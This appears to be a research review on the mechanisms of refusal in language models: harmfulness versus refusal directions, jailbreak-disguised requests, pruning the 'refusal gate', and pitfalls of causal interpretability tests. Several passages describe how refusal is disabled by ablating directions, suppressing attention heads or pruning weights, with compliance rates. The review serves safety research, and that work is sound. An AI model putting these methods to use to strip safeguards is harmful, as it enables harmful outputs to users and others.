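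### Judging a request and refusing it

The refusal direction might have represented harm, danger or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this by comparing activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token before the reply.

Activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the template grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues used differences in means to extract a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one.

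Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone don't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether the request was harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction led the model to judge harmless requests harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make it refuse requests it still judged harmless.

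This separation suggests two explanations for over-refusal. A model may misread the request, as Gemma did when researchers added the sexual-content latent to the hugging prompt. Or it may represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway, as Zhao and colleagues found. An account of the refusal signal alone would not distinguish these cases, although correcting the misreading would help only with the first.

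### When refusal fails but harm stays represented

If judging and refusing are separate, a prompt can prevent a refusal without making a harmful request look harmless. In the toy model, the defamation detector would still fire, but the refusal signal would stay at zero.

Arditi and colleagues had found part of this pattern in their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They studied a string of text that, when added after a harmful request, stopped the model from refusing, and examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the string present, these heads wrote much less along that direction, and their attention shifted from the request to the string. The harmful words were still in the prompt, but less information about them reached the refusal signal. The experiment didn't separately test whether the model still represented the request as harmful.

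Zhao and colleagues found that some methods of preventing refusal weakened the refusal signal but left the representation of harm largely unchanged. Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on that representation.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a different set of heads, in Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B. They collected pairs of plain and disguised versions of harmful requests, where the model refused the plain version but answered the disguised one. About 10,000 disguised requests yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

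About 20 heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, contributed less to the refusal signal when the request was disguised. Nearly as many heads, mostly in layers 5 to 12, contributed more. The two groups responded similarly to the words of the original request, but the text added to disguise it lowered the early group's contribution and raised the later group's.

To test whether the early heads mattered, Yin and colleagues shifted their outputs to oppose the refusal signal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight early heads raised the rate of harmful compliance from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while changing about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%. Yin and colleagues conclude that suppressing the early heads is enough to prevent refusal, but that real attacks may also work in other ways.

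This seems to conflict with the swapping experiment, in which Llama-3's detection heads had almost no effect on its refusal heads. But Chu and colleagues replaced each head's output with one it produces on a harmless prompt, while Yin and colleagues subtracted a vector that could push the output outside its usual range. They also chose their heads differently. The early heads may be able to block refusal when their outputs are changed enough, even if their normal outputs contribute little to it. Replacing the eight heads' outputs with those they produce on harmless prompts would test this.

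This experiment gives weaker evidence that harm stays represented. Disguising the request reduced the average activation size in the middle-layer heads by 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. Yin and colleagues also measured each head's contribution to the refusal direction, so the remaining activation could be a refusal signal rather than a judgment of harm.

Their detector, which reads the activations that best separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones, gives more direct evidence. On WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised requests, it scored 0.907 out of 1 for Qwen-7B on a measure that penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms. The model's own refusals, treated as a detector, scored only 0.483. The network therefore contained information about harm even when the model did not use it to refuse.

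How much of the harm representation survives a disguised request varies between models. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised requests that succeeded with plain versions that the model refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, disguising the request reduced the refusal latents by 40% and the harm latents by only 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduced them by 73% and 49%. It is therefore fair to say that refusal fails while harm stays represented in Llama, but this is only partly true of Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues describe a third case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer a disguised request because it had not yet identified the dangerous subject.

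### The gate and what lies behind it

When refusal fails, another mechanism in the model has to produce the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, investigated whether the ability to produce harmful answers depends on the same weights as refusal. They set the weights that mattered most for harmful answers to zero, while sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters in this way greatly reduced harmful answers.

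Orgad and colleagues call refusal a gate, because it can block abilities that remain intact behind it. They reasoned that if refusal really works this way, disabling a few consecutive transformer blocks (another name for layers) should have the same effect as disabling refusal weights throughout the model. They divided each model in half, pruned only the refusal weights in one half, and kept narrowing the range for as long as the effect stayed within 0.05 of the full effect. The effect was a score from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically the model answered harmful requests. They ran a similar search on the weights behind harmful answers:

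| Model | Total blocks | Smallest range found for refusal | Smallest range found for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 blocks (11–15) | 16 blocks (2–17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 blocks (24–29) | None within half the model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 blocks (40–46) | None within half the model |

The location of the gate agrees with earlier work. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from layer 12 of Llama-3 8B, and Yeo and colleagues took theirs from layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. A gate several blocks wide might explain why Llama-3.1-8B still refused many requests when Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction at only one layer.

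The contrast with harmful answers is less certain because Orgad and colleagues used different pruning methods for the two searches. The method they used for refusal removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method does when applied to refusal, which may be part of the reason that pruning a few blocks is enough to disable refusal. A fairer comparison would remove similar numbers of weights in both searches.

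Other tests support the idea that producing harmful answers is separate from recognising harm. In one, the researchers supplied the opening words of a reply so that the model could not start with a refusal. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.55 to 0.04, yet the model still labelled every harmful request as harmful. Pruning did impair its judgment of harmless requests, 32% of which it labelled as harmful, up from 2%.

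After the larger cut to remove refusal, Qwen2.5-14B also gave confused explanations of why requests were harmful. When asked what was wrong with a request about pirating software, it answered that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to pirate-themed games. This model therefore seems to use some of the same weights to refuse requests and to explain why they are harmful.

Safety training also appears to change more than the refusal gate. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo-3-7B with refusal disabled, limiting the loss of trivia accuracy to ten percentage points. Pruning could reduce harmful answers by at most 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, but by 94.1% after preference training. The weights behind harmful answers had become easier to separate from the rest, although Orgad and colleagues say that establishing which part of the training caused this would require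 a controlled experiment.

### Late layers, small sets of neurons and spare latents

In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the two models they examined layer by layer, most of these neurons were in the last tenth of the layers, rather than in the middle, where other studies have found refusal. Switching off the selected neurons reduced refusals from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 86% to 18% in Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B.

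The middle and late locations can both be right if the middle layers write the refusal signal and the late neurons help turn it into words. This experiment identified refusals by keyword search, and the effect was smaller when a judge scored how harmful the replies were. The judge's scores rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models and only 6% in the Llama models. At least in Llama, the late neurons seem to explain the presence of refusal phrases better than the absence of harmful answers.

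These neurons' location may also have little to do with refusal. Herring and colleagues found the same concentration in the last layers for every task they examined, and in base models too. A method that ranks neurons by the raw difference in their activations will select more neurons from layers where activations vary widely, whatever the task.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also point to late layers, particularly their MLP blocks. In six models, four of them base models, they patched activations from harmless prompts into matching harmful ones and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those for the harmless prompt. Changing one word of a prompt can alter the next token for many reasons, especially in a base model that rarely refuses, so the result explains a difference in next-token probabilities that may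 or may not involve refusal.

This explains an apparent contradiction with the pruning experiments. Pruning the weights for harmful answers in only the second half of Llama-3.1-8B left its score at 0.67, the same as without pruning, so late layers alone could not explain its harmful answers. The late MLP blocks could still have a large effect on the next token. Ganguli and Moraffah go beyond their evidence when they conclude that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful generation. The small groups of neurons they tested had effects of around one ten-thousandth, with no clear peak in the late layers. We would also expect this result if many neurons each contributed a little.

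| Account | Proposed location | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues, refusal | Five to seven consecutive blocks | Harmful answers to plain requests |
| Orgad and colleagues, harmful answers | Weights spread over at least half the model | Harmful answers with refusal disabled |
| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of MLP neurons, mostly late | Mainly refusal phrases |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Late MLP blocks | Next-token probabilities |

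A search may also miss backup components because they are inactive. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) looked for small sets of latents whose removal turned refusals into compliance in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It found evidence of redundant latents that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

Such latents are compatible with a narrow gate if they are in the same few blocks or depend on a signal that those blocks write. If some are elsewhere and work independently, the model should still refuse after the gate's weights are removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning blocks 11 to 15 had as much effect as pruning refusal weights throughout the model, which suggests that independent backups contribute little to refusal on those test requests. But removing a few latents leaves the rest of a block working, so a set of latents could look replaceable even though the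 block as a whole is not.

### A refusal circuit before alignment?

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that base models, which have not yet had safety training, already contain circuits that make up under 1% of the model's parameters and can produce refusals on their own. To find these circuits, they trained a mask to choose which MLP neurons to keep, without changing the model's weights. The chosen neurons had to produce refusals to harmful requests, and the model without them had to produce harmful answers.

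With only the chosen MLP neurons active, all three models refused all 50 harmful requests in a test. The full models had refused between about 16% and 48%. The increase is far too large to be chance, but the test was too small to rule out occasional answers. A circuit that answered 6% of harmful requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 50.

The more serious problem is that Yu and colleagues did not report testing the isolated circuit on harmless requests. A network that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would also score 100%. The training did not reward the circuit for answering harmless requests, so it created no pressure to distinguish them from harmful ones. The result shows that a small set of neurons can make the model produce refusals, but not that they can make it refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

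Yu and colleagues later used XSTest's harmless prompts, but on complete models after safety training that changed only the circuit's neurons. Llama-3-8B refused 0.8% of these prompts before the training and 1.6% after. This shows that the circuit can be trained without causing much over-refusal, but not how the circuit behaves alone, because the rest of the model was also active. The isolation test didn't fully isolate the circuit either, since Yu and colleagues masked only MLP neurons and left every attention head in place.

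The removal test is more informative about what the full models do. Switching off the circuit in Llama-3-8B reduced refusals from 55% to zero and raised harmful compliance from 48% to 91%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left compliance at 49%. The comparison was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where switching off the circuit raised compliance from 33% to 89%, but switching off random neurons also raised it to 64%. The third model, a version of Mistral, had already been instruction-tuned, so it gives little evidence about base models.

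Even the clear result in Llama is hard to interpret, because the mask's training rewarded harmful answers from the model without the circuit and so was bound to favour neurons whose removal has that effect. The researchers could check whether they had found an existing mechanism or assembled a new one by running the same search for an arbitrary stock reply, or in a network with random weights. If the search succeeded there too, its success in base models would be weak evidence about refusal. Separate searches of the same model produced circuits that overlapped by only 26% on average. This could mean that the model has several ways to refuse, as Yu and colleagues believe, or that many different sets of neurons can be made to produce a refusal.

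Herring and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about base models. They found neurons in late layers that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, much as in chat models. Changing these neurons' activity altered the content of replies but did not consistently change refusals. They concluded that later training turns these neurons into a refusal mechanism.

The two groups disagree about whether a base model already contains a mechanism that makes it refuse. Both tested the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 61% of the harmful requests used by Yu and colleagues but only 20% of those used by Herring and colleagues. The lower rate left less room for a reduction. The requests came from different datasets, and the chat template that Yu and colleagues used in their search may also encourage a base model to imitate a cautious assistant. Their search could find any neurons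 whose removal stopped refusals, while Herring and colleagues considered only those with the largest differences in activation.

The earlier evidence that base models contain at most a partial precursor of the refusal direction fits a position between the two. A base model could represent harm and have some tendency to imitate refusals, with only a weak connection between them. Testing the isolated circuit on matched harmful and harmless requests would show whether it contains that connection or only the tendency to refuse.

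## One control, several kinds of refusal

In the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, one direction controlled whether the model refused harmful requests. Their experiments did not settle whether other directions could do the same, or whether models also use that direction when they decline for other reasons, such as being unable to listen to a recording. Later studies found many directions that control refusal, and several kinds of refusal that partly persist when one direction is removed.

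### Searching for more directions

A difference between average activations cannot show how many other vectors would control refusal equally well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them with gradient descent, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce a penalty while the model's weights stay fixed. The penalty is high if the model still refuses harmful requests with the vector's direction removed, if it still answers harmless requests with the direction added, or if removing the direction changes its replies to harmless requests.

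In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the search found directions that controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, and sometimes better, with smaller side effects. Removing the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA from 55.8% to 47.8%, while removing the new direction lowered it only to 51.4%. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the new directions. Some of the loss of truthfulness in the 2024 experiments may therefore have come from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

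Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ and contains every mixture of them that uses no negative amounts:

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}.$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The definition excludes negative amounts because they would push the model towards answering. Every direction in the cone must control refusal, so the search applied its penalty to random mixtures as well as to the $b_i$ themselves.

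It found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. But among 256 directions sampled from each cone, the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so the original direction is not the only one that controls refusal. But this doesn't mean that the model has many refusal mechanisms. The researchers trained every direction to reproduce the same target replies, which they had generated by removing or adding the original direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

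### When two directions act independently

Removing one of two perpendicular directions from an activation leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and these may have a different component along the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later activations expressed the other.

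They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if, at every layer $l$ considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big),$$

and the same holds with $\lambda$ and $\mu$ swapped. In words, removing one direction must not change how closely the activation aligns with the other. The researchers added violations of this rule to the penalty, measured at the last token of harmful prompts, and still found several directions that controlled refusal. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped more refusals than removing the original direction.

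Two directions can pass the independence test even if the model has only one rule for refusing, so the test doesn't establish Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Suppose a model computes two independent components, $a$ and $b$, and refuses if $a+b\ge 6$. A harmful request has $a=4$ and $b=3$, while a harmless one has $a=0$ and $b=3$. Removing either component stops the model from refusing the harmful request, and adding 3 to either one makes it refuse the harmless request. Changing one component never affects the other, so the two directions pass the test.

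In this example, $b$ controls refusal, but it is 3 for both requests, so it does not explain why the model refused one and answered the other. Similarly, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along any direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, at the layer and position where the researchers took the means. Removing such a direction might stop refusals by disabling something that refusal needs, rather than by removing the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests.

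### Eleven reasons not to comply

Joad and colleagues instead looked for directions by comparing several kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They took 11 categories of non-compliance from four datasets. Seven concern safety or content rules, such as those against hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain requests that a model cannot properly fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

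For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. Different prompts from the same category gave nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.95. In Gemma, directions for different categories typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but the similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and crime, and −0.06 between incomplete requests and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

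Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma strongly enough made it refuse 98% to 100% of harmful requests and 88% to 100% of benign ones. The directions differed more at moderate strengths, but mainly in how strongly each had to be added to reach nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. At strength 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of benign ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person gave almost the same result, 100% and 66%, at strength 60.

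They had different effects on the reasons the model gave. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied, under the direction for incomplete requests, that it couldn't understand the question. Under the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. To measure this effect, Joad and colleagues took 25 harmful requests that each model normally refuses, added each direction and had a language model classify the replies. The table gives the commonest type of reply and its share:

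| Direction added | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | Lacks the ability (100%) | Unsafe (48%) | Unsafe (64%) |
| Incomplete request | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Needs an unsupported ability | Lacks the ability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Lacks the ability (84%) |
| Help with crimes | Unsafe (88%) | Unsafe (92%) | Unsafe (100%) |

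The effect on style is clearest in Gemma. In Qwen, adding the direction for incomplete requests usually produced no refusal, although the model had refused these requests before. So the claim that any refusal direction makes the model refuse holds better in Gemma than in Qwen.

Another experiment on Gemma-2-9B changed the wording of refusals while keeping the decision to refuse nearly constant. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, started with questions about the model itself that it already declined to answer, such as requests for its system prompt. They then added a direction computed from harmful requests. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but its use of words and phrases about harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors of the same size gave at most 2.2. The test used only ten prompts, but all ten showed the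 change at the highest strength. The reverse intervention, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests, had a much weaker effect on wording.

### Why adding a direction reveals so little

Different directions can produce the same trade-off. For example, suppose later layers read refusal along a unit vector $w$, and the model refuses if the component along $w$ is at least 2, but a researcher has found a different unit vector $d$, with $w\cdot d=0.5$.

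Adding $\alpha d$ to an activation raises the component along $w$ by $0.5\alpha$, so adding twice as much $d$ has the same effect as adding $w$. If the model then refuses, this shows that $d$ has a positive component along $w$, but not that the model reads $d$.

Removal gives a different result. If the activation is $4w$, its component along $d$ is $4\times0.5=2$, so removing $d$ leaves

$$w\cdot(4w-2d)=4-2\times 0.5=3.$$

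The model still refuses. Removing $w$ itself would have left 0. In general, if the cosine similarity is $c$, steering needs $1/c$ times the strength, and removal leaves a share $1-c^2$ of the signal:

| Cosine similarity with $w$ | Steering strength needed | Signal left after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 times | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 19% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 75% |
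| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 84% |

Adding a direction can also be uninformative because later layers ignore part of it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of a small steering vector $v$ on the output as approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ summarises the later layers. If $Ju=0$ for some vector $u$, then

$$J(v+u)=Jv,$$

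so $v$ and $v+u$ steer the model in the same way. They tested steering for five traits, such as politeness and formality, in two models. Adding random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector usually made little difference. In their most striking case, two vectors for sentiment had a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects. This could also happen if neither vector had much effect, so the algebra is stronger evidence than this example.

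### What survives removal

Removal tests separated the directions much more clearly. Joad and colleagues removed each category's direction from Gemma and tested the model on 227 requests it normally refused, from all 11 categories. No single-category direction stopped more than 14.1% of the refusals, and most stopped fewer than 2%. Removing the hate-speech direction stopped 0.4%, although adding it had made the model refuse everything. The calculation would give this pattern if each direction overlapped only partly with the one Gemma uses.

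One other direction, computed from a selected set of safety prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, stopped 75.8% of the refusals. Another direction from the same dataset stopped only 1.8%, so the choice of prompts can matter greatly even within one dataset.

In a separate test, the researchers removed a safety direction and measured refusals in each category, using 47 requests per category that Gemma originally refused. These percentages of requests still led to refusals:

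| Category | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs an unsupported ability | 45% | 38% | 28% |

In Gemma, removing the safety direction eliminated refusals about hate speech and crime but left roughly a third to a half of the refusals in the four non-safety categories. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because those models may not have refused every request to begin with.

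Some of the remaining refusals may not come from a second refusal mechanism. For example, a model can't summarise a document that is missing from the request. If it responds with a request for the document, the WildGuard classifier may count that response as a refusal.

A single readout could also produce this pattern. In the calculation, suppose a safety request produces the activation $4d$ and an incomplete request produces $4w$. Their components along $w$ are 2 and 4, so the model refuses both. Removing $d$ reduces these components to 0 and 3, so the model refuses only the incomplete request. The safety direction doesn't explain the second refusal, even though both refusals depend on $w$.

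If all refusals shared one readout, removing a single direction should stop them all. Removing the selected safety direction came fairly close in Qwen-7B, stopping 92.4% of refusals in the safety and content categories and 75.7% in the others. In Gemma, it stopped 95.7% of the first group but only 25.0% of the second. Removing any of the other directions that Joad and colleagues tried in Gemma stopped at most 40.6% of the non-safety refusals. Qwen may therefore use largely the same signal for both groups, but there is less evidence for a common signal in Gemma.

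Khindkar and Povarova also found some separation between kinds of refusal in Gemma. They removed 250 sparse autoencoder latents associated with harmful requests, which reduced refusals of such requests from 100% to 55% without affecting refusals of questions about the model itself. Removing 250 latents associated with those questions reduced refusals of them from 100% to 35%, but reduced refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

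That drop to 35% overstates how much more Gemma cooperated. When a language model classified the replies to questions about Gemma itself, formal refusals fell from 65% to 40%, but evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% that were neither. The latents seem to affect how Gemma declines these questions more than whether it answers them. Khindkar and Povarova favour the explanation that the two categories use separate circuits, because removing the latents had different effects at different layers, but the categories could also have separate inputs to a shared refusal signal.

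### A shared core and specialised latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared by different refusals. For each category, they ranked Gemma's latents by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on benign requests it answered, and kept the top 1,000. At layer 20, about 1,170 latents appeared in at least one of the 11 lists, and 893 of those appeared in all of them. The researchers describe a shared core of refusal features and a tail of specialised ones that shape the style of a refusal. Some specialised latents respond to requests for exact predictions of the future, and others to requests for help with crimes.

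This fits the steering results, since directions built from many of the same latents could all trigger refusal while adding different reasons. But the size of the core is uncertain. Most categories used the same pool of benign prompts, so some shared latents may reflect what is unusual about that pool rather than what refusals have in common. The sparse autoencoder typically uses only about 91 latents for one activation at this layer, so a list of 1,000 latents may also include many that have little to do with refusal.

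The labels are also uncertain. A language model labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. It labelled latent 550 as harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as unsupported types of media when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. A latent that looks specialised in one dataset may therefore have a broader role.

### Not knowing and not being willing

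The comparisons between categories used prompts that differed in many ways besides the reason for refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 matched sets of four questions. In one set, the questions ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named neighbour, the Library of Congress and the management office of the user's building. A model should decline the question about the character because it cannot know the answer, and the one about the neighbour because the number is private. It can answer the other two.

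They compared three chat models and a version of each with further training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed the difference in mean activations between the refused questions and the matching answerable ones. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models. This is much higher than the 0.30 that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma between their general safety direction and the direction for requests that need an unsupported ability. The two studies compared different categories, but matching the prompts may also have raised the similarity by removing irrelevant differences between the directions.

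Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction halfway between them. This follows from the cosine similarity, so it is not additional evidence. If two unit vectors have similarity $c$, each has a component of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along the direction halfway between them, so even perpendicular vectors would have a component of 0.71.

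Tests with simple classifiers gave separate evidence that the two kinds of refusal overlap. A classifier trained to tell refused safety questions from answerable ones was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

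Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The asymmetry they found, with classifiers doing well on knowledge questions and poorly on safety questions, could also come from the questions. Many of the knowledge questions mention something fictional or non-existent, and a classifier could learn to recognise this without learning anything about refusal. Models contain circuitry for deciding whether they know a name, so this cue is probably available in the activations.

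The researchers call refusal a "commit-then-specify" process, in which the model commits to refusing and later layers supply the reason. As evidence, they show that a component specific to knowledge refusals stays near zero for most of the network and becomes large only in the final layers. But the classifiers distinguished the two kinds of refusal from the early layers onwards, so the model seems to have some information about the reason well before it expresses it. The late layers may mainly turn this information into words. Adding the two directions to answerable questions generally increased refusals, though much less in Gemma than in Llama. As the calculation shows, this is weak evidence that models normally use those directions.

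In models that process images, refusals based on missing evidence also overlap with more general ones. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) reports that adding a direction derived from refusals over inadequate visual evidence increased refusals that cited the evidence but also produced generic refusals.

### What remains of the single-direction claim

The claim also depends on how a model produces its answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they reply. Steering at the template tokens turned at most 43% of refusals into compliance when the original reasoning was kept. The figure rose to 70% when the researchers suppressed the reasoning. The written reasoning therefore helps maintain a refusal after an intervention on the prompt.

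In many chat models that reply without written reasoning, researchers can find a direction that affects refusal. Removing it stops most refusals of harmful requests under the tested prompts, and adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Its role in other kinds of refusal varies between models, and an account of it alone does not explain the reasons a model gives. Many other directions can also cause refusals, and some can stop them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "refusal is mediated by a single direction".

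## How causal tests can hide the rest of the mechanism

Researchers had to narrow the single-direction claim even though the direction had passed its original tests. Causal tests show that a part of a network can affect a behaviour, but networks that work in quite different ways can give the same test results. An intervention may leave a second mechanism for the behaviour unchanged, or it may create an effect that does not contribute to the network's ordinary behaviour.

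### Two routes to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability methods make similar false discoveries, but that redundancy inside networks is a bigger problem than poor statistics.

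In its example of redundancy, two components, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. The output $Y$ is 1 if $A$ or $B$ is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$.

If a researcher keeps $A$ and fixes $B$ at 0, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone reproduces the behaviour. Removing $A$ from the full network doesn't change the output, because $B$ still supplies the answer. Both results also hold with $A$ and $B$ swapped. The circuits containing $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together therefore all get a perfect faithfulness score.

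Preferring the smallest circuit makes matters worse, because it rules out the only one of the three that describes the whole network. It also leaves $A$ and $B$ tied. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two alike must give them the same score.

Researchers can avoid this problem by intervening on one component at a time and comparing the network's output with what each circuit predicts. A circuit that omits a component predicts that changing that component will not affect the output.

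| Intervention | Full network | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | $A$ and $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | 0 | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | 0 | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components is right in every row. Setting $A$ to 0 has no effect on the network's output. This contradicts the account that names $A$ alone, which predicts that the output drops to 0, but it could also be misread as showing that $A$ is irrelevant. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small also compares the network with the proposed circuit after removing the same components from both.

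The example is easy because we already know where both routes are. In a large network, a second route may operate only on some inputs, and the paper acknowledges that finding interventions that separate such routes is an open problem. Until someone finds them, it recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence.

### Self-repair

In the example, $A$ and $B$ are both active all the time. Components of a language model can also change what they do when a researcher removes another one. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, backup heads took over.

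McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random parts of a network during training.

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose a head normally adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", and later components add 2 more than usual when a researcher ablates it. The logit then falls by only 1. To detect the repair, the researcher can ablate the head again while holding the later components at their original values, and the logit falls by 3. This second ablation measures what the head contributes in an ordinary run, while the first measures the net effect of losing it.

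*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that later components compensate only partly for an ablated head, and by an amount that varies between inputs. Researchers therefore have no standard correction to apply to their ablation results. In refusal, some latents seem to stay dormant until a researcher suppresses earlier ones, so an ablation could miss them on one set of prompts and trigger them on another.

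More recent measurements suggest that layers counteract one another even without an intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each layer added to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If layers only built on earlier layers' output, their contributions should be unrelated or point the same way. Independent random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, and in the OLMo models it emerged gradually during pretraining.

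Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds directly to the one before it by scaling the earlier layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. Removing it reversed the effect, most clearly in the early layers, where the next layer's output now pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution. They warn that removal puts a model in a state it never normally enters, and that this compensation may be separate from the correction seen in normal operation.

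In a linear approximation, the next layer appeared to cancel some directions almost completely and strengthen others by about half. Researchers may therefore find a signal at one layer that the next layer removes. Before claiming that a layer "writes" a signal, they need to check that the signal is still present in later layers.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

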